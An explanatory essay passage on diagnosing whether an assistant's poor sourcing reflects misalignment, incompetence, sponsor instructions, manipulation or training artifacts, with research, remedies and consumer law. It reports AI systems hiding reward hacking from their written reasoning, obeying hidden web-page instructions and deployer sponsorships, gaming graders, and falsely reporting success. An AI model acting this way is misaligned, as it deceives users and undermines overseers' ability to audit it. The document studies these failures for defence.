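*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google used the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words about reward hacking (taking shortcuts to earn reward) became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

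In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Mentions therefore probably became rarer in the other run because training put pressure on the reasoning.

This was one small run, and it didn't involve choosing sources. But if a company penalised any mention of sponsors in an assistant's reasoning, the assistant might likewise keep favouring sponsors and stop mentioning them there.

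Written reasoning may also become less complete for technical reasons, leaving auditors less to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models.

If the homeowner's assistant never mentions a sponsor in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that no sponsor influenced it. A mention is more useful. If the assistant wrote that the retailer's partners should come first, the auditor would know which line of the system prompt to delete to test whether the sources change.

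## Which of these causes count as misalignment with the user?

Even after tests have shown why the homeowner's assistant read only sales pages, people can disagree about whether to call the cause misalignment, because they define the word differently. Some definitions depend on what the assistant was trying to do. Others depend on how it behaved, how it balances the interests of everyone involved, or what the company behind it owes the user.

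Under the broader definitions, all five causes can count as misalignment. If only the assistant's aims matter, the two that clearly count are the assistant's own goals and a deployer's instructions to put something else ahead of the user.

### What the assistant is trying to do

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This is intent alignment, and it concerns motives rather than knowledge or ability. In the paper's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Similarly, an assistant could wrongly assume that the homeowner cares mostly about price and still be aligned.

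Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are less urgent and need different techniques. He also calls his definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what it means for an AI to try to do something. The goal an AI was optimised for in training may not be what it is trying to achieve, just as most people aren't trying to maximise reproduction even though evolution optimised humans for it.

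*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, turned the idea into a test. A model is misaligned if it gives a worse answer even though it could have given the one the user would prefer and could have told that the user wanted it. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, either alone or after three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code anyway helped only a little.

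Codex could evidently have written better code. The researchers assumed, without testing this, that Codex could also learn to recognise a request for correct code. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had confused Codex, because its training data contained plenty of bad code.

An auditor could apply the same test to the homeowner's assistant by asking it to find independent tests of heat pumps and, separately, asking what kind of evidence a buyer would want. If it can find the tests and answers the question correctly, its use of three sales pages counts as misalignment.

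It is hard to judge an AI's aims without being influenced by the results. *ConflictBench* (2026) gives a judge instructions for sorting an AI's failures into lack of ability and failure of values, mainly by reading the AI's written reasoning. The instructions describe this as a test of intent, not capability. Yet the judge must also blame the AI's values if the AI's final action directly caused the bad outcome, even though a well-meaning AI could cause one by mistake.

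### How the assistant behaves

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies misalignment without judging the agent's motives. It examines 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents, and counts a misalignment when an agent departed from the programmer's instructions or intentions and the programmer objected.

They found 16,118 such episodes. In 38% of them, the agent broke an explicit constraint, such as an instruction not to mark a task as done without approval. In 27%, it misread what the programmer wanted. For example, one programmer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. Christiano would probably call that agent aligned.

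This definition is practical because people can often see a departure without knowing its cause. The researchers couldn't determine the cause in 27% of episodes, and two human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

But the method depends on the user noticing a problem. Programmers can run the code and see it fail. A homeowner who has never heard of the field study has no reason to object to three sales pages, so the method would count no misalignment in that conversation.

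An auditor who judges by results may also decide afterwards what the user must have intended. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure, and compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. If the recommended pump breaks because of a manufacturing fault that nobody knew about, the assistant wasn't misaligned. The auditor should therefore write down what the homeowner wants before reading the answer.

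The answer depends on what the AI should be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that aligning an AI with someone's instructions is very different from aligning it with their intentions, interests or values. For the homeowner, the AI should still be aligned with the intention behind the request.

A stricter version counts departures as misalignment only when they are consistent. Hägele and colleagues treat the systematic part of a model's error as misalignment and the random part as something closer to an industrial accident. But inability can cause errors just as consistently as a wrong aim can, so this version can still count a capability limit as misalignment.

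### How it balances four parties

Gabriel and Keeling, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), define alignment as a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. Their cases include an assistant that manipulates its user to serve the developer's goals, and one that harms its user without benefiting anyone, for instance because it breaks.

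An assistant can also meet this definition while being too loyal to its user. If the homeowner asks for fake reviews to punish a manufacturer, an assistant that writes them is intent-aligned with the homeowner but harms other people for the homeowner's sake.

It is hard to decide what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and Keeling want to base this decision on principles from a fair public process. Until such principles exist, an auditor has to judge how much a shop's AI assistant may favour the shop.

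### What the company owes the user

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI companies can have the duties of a fiduciary, meaning someone who undertakes to act in another person's interest and on whose judgement that person relies. There are four duties:

- **Loyalty:** not putting the company's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's.
- **Care:** making competent decisions, which includes finding out about problems the company could detect.
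- **Good faith:** changing the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship.
- **Candour:** telling users the facts they need to protect themselves.

A conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. In Lange's example, a trustee invests a trust's money in a business from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the investment does well, because the beneficiaries can't rely on her judgement when she has such a conflict.

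The distinction between loyalty and care is useful in judging how an assistant was trained. Users' satisfaction is an imperfect guide to their interests. If a company trains its assistant on it, Lange considers this a competence problem first, and so a matter of care. It becomes a matter of loyalty if the company knows the measure is failing users and keeps it because a better one would reduce engagement.

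Lange argues that an AI company can take on these duties without agreeing to them, by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, even if the contract denies it. Legal scholars have objected to earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange therefore limits the argument to assistants that people use and rely on over a long period.

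### The five causes under each definition

The table assumes that the homeowner wanted independent evidence and got three sales pages. "The company" means whoever controls the relevant part of the system, because Lange assigns duties according to who has control.

| Cause | Intent | Behaviour | Relationship | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | No | Yes | Yes, if it harms the user | Only if the company failed to take proper care |
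| Training artifact | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if it harms the user | A failure of care, or of loyalty if the company keeps it for profit |
| Deployer's instructions | With the user, yes, if they put something else first | Yes | Yes, if they favour the deployer too much | A breach of loyalty, even without harm |
| Third-party manipulation | No, if the assistant was deceived | Yes | Probably, if it harms the user | A failure of care, if the company did too little to prevent it |
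| The system's own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they come at the user's expense | A failure of care, if the company did too little to detect them |

The behaviour column has the same entry in every row because all five causes produced the same answer. An auditor can use the behavioural definition to establish that the assistant failed the homeowner, but not to tell which cause was responsible.

The relationship definition doesn't clearly cover a seller who manipulates the assistant, because the seller is neither its developer nor society as a whole. Lange doesn't work through that case or the case of an AI with its own goals, so the duty column's entries for those two cases extend the duty of care to them. The entries in that column also depend on the company's conduct rather than the AI's. An assistant could have a hidden goal even though the company had looked carefully for one and so hadn't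 breached its duty.

### An assistant that obeys a sponsor

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that alignment is a relation between two things. A retailer's assistant that promotes the retailer's pumps, as most models did with sponsored flights, is aligned with its deployer, but it is misaligned with the user if it puts those sales ahead of finding the homeowner a good pump.

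Some definitions of misalignment leave out the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. OpenAI intends its models to follow most of a deployer's instructions, so a model that promotes a sponsor because the deployer told it to may be working as intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from the think tank CSIS, instead considers what "developers or users" intended, so the same model can count as misaligned if its user didn't intend it to promote the sponsor.

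A shop could reply that customers expect it to promote its own products, which is a good defence when they know what they are getting. Gabriel and Keeling say an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits them on request, in the way they expect. Someone who asks a retailer's assistant which of its pumps is quietest expects to hear only about that retailer's pumps. But if they ask which of two pumps is better, they expect a comparison on merit, and an answer influenced by an undisclosed payment would not meet that expectation.

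Lange's argument is stricter, because under it a conflict of interest exists even if the retailer's pump is the better one. That standard would be harsh for an ordinary shop, but asking a shop's assistant one question probably doesn't create the long-term reliance that Lange requires. The homeowner probably does rely in that way on a general assistant they have used for months and told all about the house, so the same paid recommendation from it would be a more serious breach of trust.

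If a deployer allows an assistant only one search and the assistant does its best with it, the assistant is still trying to serve the homeowner, so it isn't misaligned in Christiano's sense. The deployer has failed the homeowner by setting the cap so low.

### An assistant that a seller deceives

In Christiano's view, an assistant can be aligned even if it lacks knowledge. If a manufacturer disguises an advertisement as an independent test and the assistant is fooled, the assistant is still trying to help the homeowner.

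By contrast, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes misunderstanding a task under "misaligned goals", along with being misled by a third party, such as by following malicious instructions on a website. It puts "execution errors" in a separate category. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, calls the division reasonable but suggests splitting "misaligned goals" according to why the model is trying to do the wrong thing.

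Cases where an assistant obeys an order hidden in a web page can reasonably be divided by whether it recognises who the order came from. Suppose a homeowner asks which pump to buy, and a page the assistant reads contains a hidden order to recommend pump A. If the assistant mistakes the order for the homeowner's own instruction, it is pursuing the wrong objective, but only because it is trying to do what the homeowner wants, like an employee who obeys a forged memo. If it can tell that the order came from a seller and obeys anyway, it is no longer trying to serve the homeowner.

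An auditor could check this by labelling the order as the seller's and running the task again. An assistant that had been deceived about who wrote the order should then stop obeying it. If it continues, either it isn't trying to serve the homeowner or it can't use the label. To tell which, the auditor should also ask it who wrote the order.

### A bad habit or a learned goal

Training artifacts are the most disputed case because people can describe the same behaviour as a defect or as a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a game, where the coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent learned the wrong lesson from its training, but it could equally be called a habit of going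 to one place.

The two descriptions can make different predictions. Suppose the assistant normally runs one search and cites three sales pages, and an auditor removes one of those pages from the index. A system with a goal finds another way to reach it when the usual way is blocked, so an assistant that has learned to aim for three links should search again or open another page until it has three. An assistant that just has a habit of stopping after one search and three results might answer with two links.

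Under the Codex paper's test, an assistant is misaligned if it could have found independent evidence and could tell that the homeowner wanted it, whether it acted from a goal or a habit. This is reasonable for training artifacts, because the user loses just as much in either case and the company can correct both.

However, the test can become too broad. It counts a model as capable if a little further training brings out the right behaviour, provided that the training reveals an ability instead of adding one, and it is often hard to tell which has happened. For example, the small Qwen model in the medical interviews seemed unable to tell when it had enough information, and further training largely fixed this. If we assume that the training revealed a hidden ability, the test counts what seemed to be a capability limit as misalignment.

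### Does incompetence come from misalignment?

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that many apparently stupid mistakes result from training an AI towards the wrong goal. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might have poor aim, or it might have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't, and the child was wearing one.

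The post applies this to chatbots. They invent facts because training rewarded guesses, and they flatter users because human raters preferred answers that agreed with them. In both cases, the model can produce the better answer.

This explanation is useful when the supposed goal predicts particular mistakes. A drone with poor aim misses in every direction, while the other drone shoots children in hats and spares bareheaded soldiers. Improving their aim would make the first drone safer for civilians but the second more dangerous to anyone in a hat. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński similarly distinguish between harm from incompetence and harm from misdirected competence, and note that this distinction can lead to opposite priorities. People worried about misinformation want models to make fewer factual errors, while people worried about an AI takeover may object to work that mainly makes models more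 capable.

In the homeowner's case, training might have taught the assistant to write answers that look well sourced. If so, we would expect it to favour a polished buying guide over a plain-looking field study even after opening both, and to stop searching once it has enough links. If its misjudgements instead show no consistent bias, and it sometimes trusts an anonymous forum post over an accurate brochure, inability is the simpler explanation.

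The argument goes too far when someone infers a wrong goal from the mistake alone. Training produced or failed to prevent every error a trained model makes, so one can always say that the model learned a slightly wrong goal. A commenter on the post asks why ordinary buggy software wouldn't then be an alignment problem too. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński describe a concept of alignment, "Task Reliability", that goes nearly this far. Under it, a system is misaligned if its output falls short of the most competent possible output in any respect, so "misaligned" means little more than "imperfect".

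Some of the post's examples don't follow this distinction. It says that a coding agent may be "sincerely trying to do what the user wants" but not understand that the user wants to keep certain files. By Christiano's definition, that agent is aligned but misunderstands the user.

Invented facts are a mixed case. Kalai and colleagues' work supports the claim that scoring rewards guessing, but they also trace some errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. A model can get such a fact wrong before anyone has rewarded it for guessing. That error isn't evidence of a wrong goal, unless predicting text is itself the wrong goal, in which case every error counts as misalignment.

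### The grey zone

CSIS starts from a broad definition of misalignment and then ranks failures by seriousness. Ordinary errors, such as accidentally giving false information, are the least serious. Persistent malign objectives are the most serious, but CSIS says studies haven't demonstrated them in deployed models. In the worst current cases, which fall between these, a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because doing so advances an objective it was given or has learned.

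This helps explain why the same word can describe a bad shopping tip and an attempt to escape human control. But a case can belong in the middle group even if the objective isn't the model's own. An assistant that hides a sponsorship to promote the retailer's pumps is concealing information to advance an objective the deployer gave it. It fits that group better than an assistant that can't recognise an advertisement, even if the homeowner ends up with the same pump either way.

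The first two groups are hard to distinguish using records of what happened. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of AI systems apparently working against their users, had its automated classifier treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. It acknowledges that being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals can look alike, but expects error to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models become more capable. For example, it is harder to believe that an assistant couldn't think of searching for an independent test if it can plan a week of research.

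### A rule for deciding

An auditor can avoid much of the dispute by determining whose interests the assistant failed, where the divergence arose, and whether it persists when the assistant is more capable and better informed. The last of these is the most useful for distinguishing misalignment from incompetence.

| Cause | Where the divergence enters | With more ability | With better information |
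|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | The model or its tools | It should shrink | It shrinks if missing information was the problem |
| Training artifact | Training | It can persist | It can persist |
| Deployer's instructions | The system prompt or product settings | It persists, and the assistant may become more persuasive | It persists |
| Third-party manipulation | The pages or the search results | It shrinks if the assistant gets better at spotting it | It should shrink if the assistant was deceived |
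| The system's own goals | Probably training | It persists, and may be harder to detect | It persists |

Codex had a problem that persisted, since buggy examples did more harm in larger models. The coding sessions suggest something similar. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of misalignment fell, as did the share of episodes that involved faulty code, but the shares that involved broken constraints or false reports of success rose. This would fit with better models mainly fixing failures of ability. But Tang and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of more capable models from a change in the mix of code-editor and command-line sessions. A category's share can also rise because others shrink faster.

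If a problem disappears in a better model, the old one may have lacked ability, or the company may have changed what it rewards. A clearer test is to keep the same model and give it what it was missing, such as the field study or a note on who wrote each page. If the homeowner's assistant then recommends the pump with the better field results, its first answer was probably an honest mistake, even if the company should have prevented it. If the assistant understands the study and still recommends the sponsor's pump because of an instruction in the system prompt, it is putting the retailer's interests ahead of the homeowner's.

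## How does the cause change the remedy?

If the homeowner's assistant recommends a sponsor's pump because of a line in the system prompt, somebody has to remove the line. A better search engine won't help. But an assistant that can't tell a brochure from a field study needs more ability or better tools, which editing the prompt won't provide.

| Cause | Most promising remedy | Who can apply it | Likely result of a wrong diagnosis |
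|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | A better model, search tool or index, or a larger budget | Developer, or deployer for the tools and budget | Stricter instructions produce longer answers from the same poor sources |
| Training artifact | Different rewards or training data | Developer | The deployer pays for a bigger budget that the assistant doesn't use |
| Deployer's instructions | Disclosure, keeping advertising out of the answer, or legal limits | Deployer, legislators and regulators | A better model promotes the sponsor more skilfully |
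| Third-party manipulation | Checks on who wrote a page, and search that resists paid or planted pages | Search company, developer and deployer | The developer retrains the model while sellers keep filling the search results |
| The system's own goals | Alignment training, monitoring, and tests kept out of training | Developer | Test scores improve, but behaviour outside the tests doesn't |

Companies can easily confuse a bad habit with a limit, since both produce thin research without any bad motive. A larger budget helps an assistant that runs out of searches, but it may not help one that habitually stops early; Kirgis and colleagues' Claude agents left more than half their money unspent. If a model can't judge which pages are reliable, rewarding longer research may only teach it to read more promotional material.

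The method of correcting a habit also matters. Telling models to ignore outlets' names had little effect, whereas Song and colleagues reduced a preference for Amazon by training on balanced examples. A crude change to the reward can do harm, as when a flat penalty for searching made agents skip searches they needed.

When the deployer causes the failure, a disclosure label may not be enough. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels barely reduced the influence of a chatbot told to persuade, while a chatbot that described every book neutrally had little effect on people's choices. Keeping the sponsor's wishes out of the model's instructions therefore seems to protect users better than disclosing them.

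The right defence against manipulation depends on the method. Making shopping agents check that they had seen all the options helped against sponsored slots, but it wouldn't protect them from instructions hidden in a web page. To resist those, an assistant needs a way to treat text from web pages as information and never as instructions.

If the system has goals of its own, a better test score may not mean the problem is gone. A model that seeks a grader's approval will also score better once it learns what the grader rewards. Developers can reduce the risk of being misled by the score if they keep some tests out of training and compare the model's work when it expects to be checked with its work when it doesn't.

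### What users can do for themselves

Users can't change the reward or the system prompt, but they can change their own request. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment to test how much this helps. It used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. As before, the system prompt included an instruction to favour sponsoring airlines, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other one.

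The researchers added one of four short requests to the customer's message, none longer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each model did 100 trials with each request and 100 without any.

| Request added to the customer's message | Sponsored flight recommended: ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and be my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
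| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without discussing sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

With the table request, the average rate for the open models fell by a factor of about 47. Neither OpenAI model recommended the sponsored flight in any of its 100 trials. The highest remaining rate was 8%, for a small IBM model.

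GPT-4o judged which flight each answer recommended. Other AI judges put the open models' original rate much higher for the same answers, at 65% or 71%, but none put the rate with the table request above 1.9%. The size of the original problem is therefore uncertain, but the table request clearly reduced it.

The table request probably works because the sponsorship instruction is mild. It tells the model to favour some airlines but doesn't forbid it to list the others or pick the cheapest, so the model can do what the customer asks without clearly disobeying the deployer. Asking the model to disregard its instructions creates a direct conflict. After that request, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsor 13% of the time, compared with 0% after the table request.

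The title overstates the table's effect, though. The best-performing request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without the rule. A homeowner can't copy the rule directly, because the cheapest heat pump may be noisy or the wrong size. They would have to name their own criteria, such as noise measured after installation, and the assistant would still have to find the data.

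The method will probably fail if the deployer gives a firm order, such as never to mention a rival's products, because developers train models to put such orders above a user's request. It will probably also fail if the deployer hides the alternatives. The models in this experiment could always see both flights, but a retailer can restrict the search to its partners, and the assistant's table will then include only partners' pumps.

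A user also has to know there is something to ask about. In another test, the system prompt promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models also promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models did in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that such users are in no position to compare offers, so only safety training can protect them. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't try any of the four requests in this test, and a table of borrowing costs might have helped some people.

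### Asking a source that has other interests

Rewording a request can also work on a search engine or shop whose owner wants to sell something else. Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, searched a well-known shopping site for headsets, and the top results cost between $24.99 and $39.95. Sorting by price put a charging cord first. When they set a maximum price of $19, every headset on the first page cost less than that except the second result, which cost $21.

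The site may learn to expect that users will name a lower price limit than they would really pay. It can then give that limit less weight, and users can respond by naming a still lower one. Aryal and colleagues use game theory to work out when this process stabilizes with users still able to influence the results.

In a heat-pump version of their example, a retailer earns an extra commission, c, when it lists the more expensive pump first. It loses L in future business when a customer is dissatisfied. If the customer wants the cheaper pump, the retailer's payoffs are

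expensive pump first: c − L

cheaper pump first: 0

The retailer therefore follows the request only if c is less than L. If the commission is $300 and a lost customer is worth $500, ignoring the request costs the retailer $200. If the commission rises to $600, ignoring the request earns it $100, and rewording the request won't help. People rarely replace a heating system, so L may be small for a shop that sells only heat pumps. L is probably larger for a general assistant that people use every day.

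*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a companion paper by Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, calculates how large a conflict of interest can be before communication becomes useless in a simple case. Suppose a lender wants to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1 that matches their finances, with every score equally likely. Each applicant wants a score higher by b, and the lender can't verify what they report. The reports can influence the lender only if b is below 0.25. Below that limit, an applicant can credibly report which side of a cutoff at 0.5 − 2b they are on. If b is 0.1, the lender can learn only whether the right score is below or above 0.3.

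If the decision has several aspects, the two sides can often still communicate about the ones they agree on. A retailer that earns more from one brand might mislead the homeowner about which brand to buy, but still answer honestly about which of that brand's pumps is quietest.

The theory assumes that each side knows what the other wants, but a homeowner rarely knows a retailer's commissions. It also covers only one source at a time, whereas the homeowner can put the same question to an assistant whose owner doesn't sell heat pumps, which may work better than any rewording.

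### Which problems will better models solve?

Errors caused by a lack of ability should become rarer as models improve, although even a better model can't read a study that the index doesn't contain. Bad habits from training may persist, because a stronger model trained on the same reward can learn them too. Progress against manipulation may be temporary. A better model will spot more disguised advertisements, but sellers can use the same model to write more convincing ones.

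The problem may grow if the assistant serves someone other than the user. Knowing more about the user helps an assistant give good advice, but also helps it judge how much it can get the user to spend. When Maier and colleagues raised the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of recommending the sponsored flight rose by 78 to 80 percentage points. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points. The model was mostly responding to what the customer could afford, and a more capable assistant could estimate what a user can afford from months of conversations.

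Evidence is mixed so far on whether stronger models serve sponsors more. When the customer had already chosen another flight, GPT-4o brought up the sponsored one in 79 of 100 trials, compared with 11 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when users asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself, GPT-4o promoted sponsored study tools in 4 trials, compared with 58 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company can evidently train a model to refuse some kinds of promotion, but greater ability doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse.

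A system with its own goals could also become better at pursuing them and at passing tests. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, o3 sided with the grader much more strongly late in its capabilities training than early on. Waiting for the next model is therefore a reasonable response when a system lacks ability, but a poor one when its goals conflict with the user's.

### What the law asks about intent

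In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceiving consumers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) summarises the test as whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects their decisions. Omissions can also be deceptive. A 2015 FTC policy explains that the ban covers advertising that looks like impartial advice. An assistant that calls a pump the best choice and conceals a sponsor's payment fits that description well.

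The company's motive makes no difference, a principle that Sayyed (2026) describes as settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. A retailer couldn't defend itself by saying it sincerely believed the sponsor's pump was good.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed applying the ban on deceptive practices to how companies design their models. According to its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering a model's output away from what consumers reasonably expect may be deceptive, even if the company does it to comply with a state law. The proposal distinguishes this from errors caused by technical limits, which don't by themselves break the law. Under the proposal, it therefore matters whether a company steered its model, regardless of its reason.

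Under this approach, the assistant's use of three sales pages to answer the homeowner could be lawful or unlawful depending on the cause. A hidden instruction to favour a sponsor is a design decision, while a failed search for field studies isn't. A training artifact is harder to classify, because nobody chose it, but the company may have noticed it and kept it. A company could also be liable for a genuine limit on the assistant's ability if it made a specific promise without evidence, such as that its assistant always checks independent tests.

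Companies can avoid liability by telling users about the other objective. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the notice must be prominent enough to change what people would otherwise believe, and that a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The further the assistant departs from users' expectations, the more visible the notice has to be.

The FTC's examples are mainly about ideology, such as training a model to correct "historical injustices", rather than sponsors. Sayyed objects that the proposal treats slogans like "Like an expert in your pocket" as promises of accuracy and doesn't explain which hidden objectives would mislead people. He would limit the proposal to things someone can check, including whether a system consulted the sources it identified. That would work well for research, because a log can record which pages the assistant opened even when nobody can say which recommendation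 was best. The statement is still a proposal, and even a final version would not create new legal obligations by itself.

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). In October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The reported subjects don't include how assistants choose sources, but the marketing documents could matter if the companies promise impartial or thorough answers in them.

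European consumer law also mostly disregards intent. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts can stop an unfair practice without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. The directive bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology, so the ban plausibly covers a chatbot's list of pumps. Marketplaces that let people search several traders' products must also explain the main factors behind the ranking. But these rules do little about a shop that recommends its own brand, since nobody pays the shop for the placement.

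The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify each advertisement and who paid for it, and to explain how their recommendation systems work. It covers marketplaces and social networks, but an assistant that writes its own answers fits the definition of a platform less clearly. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a test of intent. It bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm, but the distortion can be either the aim or only the effect.

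US hacking law, by contrast, requires intent. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who said that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal statute applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally, and intent is hard to show if an agent broke in without anyone telling it to.

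### Does the diagnosis have to come first?

Some people would say that focusing on causes is the wrong priority. The homeowner ends up with the same noisy pump whether the assistant was incompetent or working for a sponsor. Finding the cause takes hundreds of runs and access that only the company has, and in the meantime more people buy the wrong pump. A company that wants to delay could keep asking for more tests.

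The causes also mix, so there may be no single right diagnosis. Duties can apply regardless of the cause. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has argued that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and Zweifel-Keegan reports that he considers talking about agents like people an attempt to avoid liability. Lange's argument that AI companies can owe their users loyalty and care also supports duties that apply whatever the cause.

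These are good reasons to protect users without waiting to learn why an assistant failed them. Even if a retailer doesn't know why its assistant gave bad advice, it can warn customers, stop the assistant from recommending expensive products or refund people who received the advice. Courts can also hold the retailer responsible without deciding whether the assistant had a goal.

A repair to the assistant, by contrast, works only if it changes something that contributed to the failure. An outcome rule doesn't specify what to change, so the company may choose whatever improves the measured outcome. If a regulator required half of all citations to go to independent sites, a retailer's assistant could comply by adding links to independent tests and still recommend the sponsor's pump. The added links would give the homeowner even less reason to suspect anything.

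Ignoring the cause also makes it easier for a company to claim a convenient one. The FTC's proposal treats steering more severely than technical error, so a company that favoured a sponsor would have a reason to call the result a hallucination. An investigator could disprove that claim with the system prompt and a log of the searches, but only if the company had kept them.

A failure with several causes is hard to explain fully, but it can be easier to fix. If a sponsor's instruction and a skewed index reinforce each other, fixing either one may prevent most of the failures. The retailer can start with the change that is cheapest and easiest to reverse, usually deleting the instruction, and then ask the same questions again. If the assistant still reads only sellers' pages, the retailer knows to check the index or the model next, and its customers are free of the sponsor's influence in the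 meantime.
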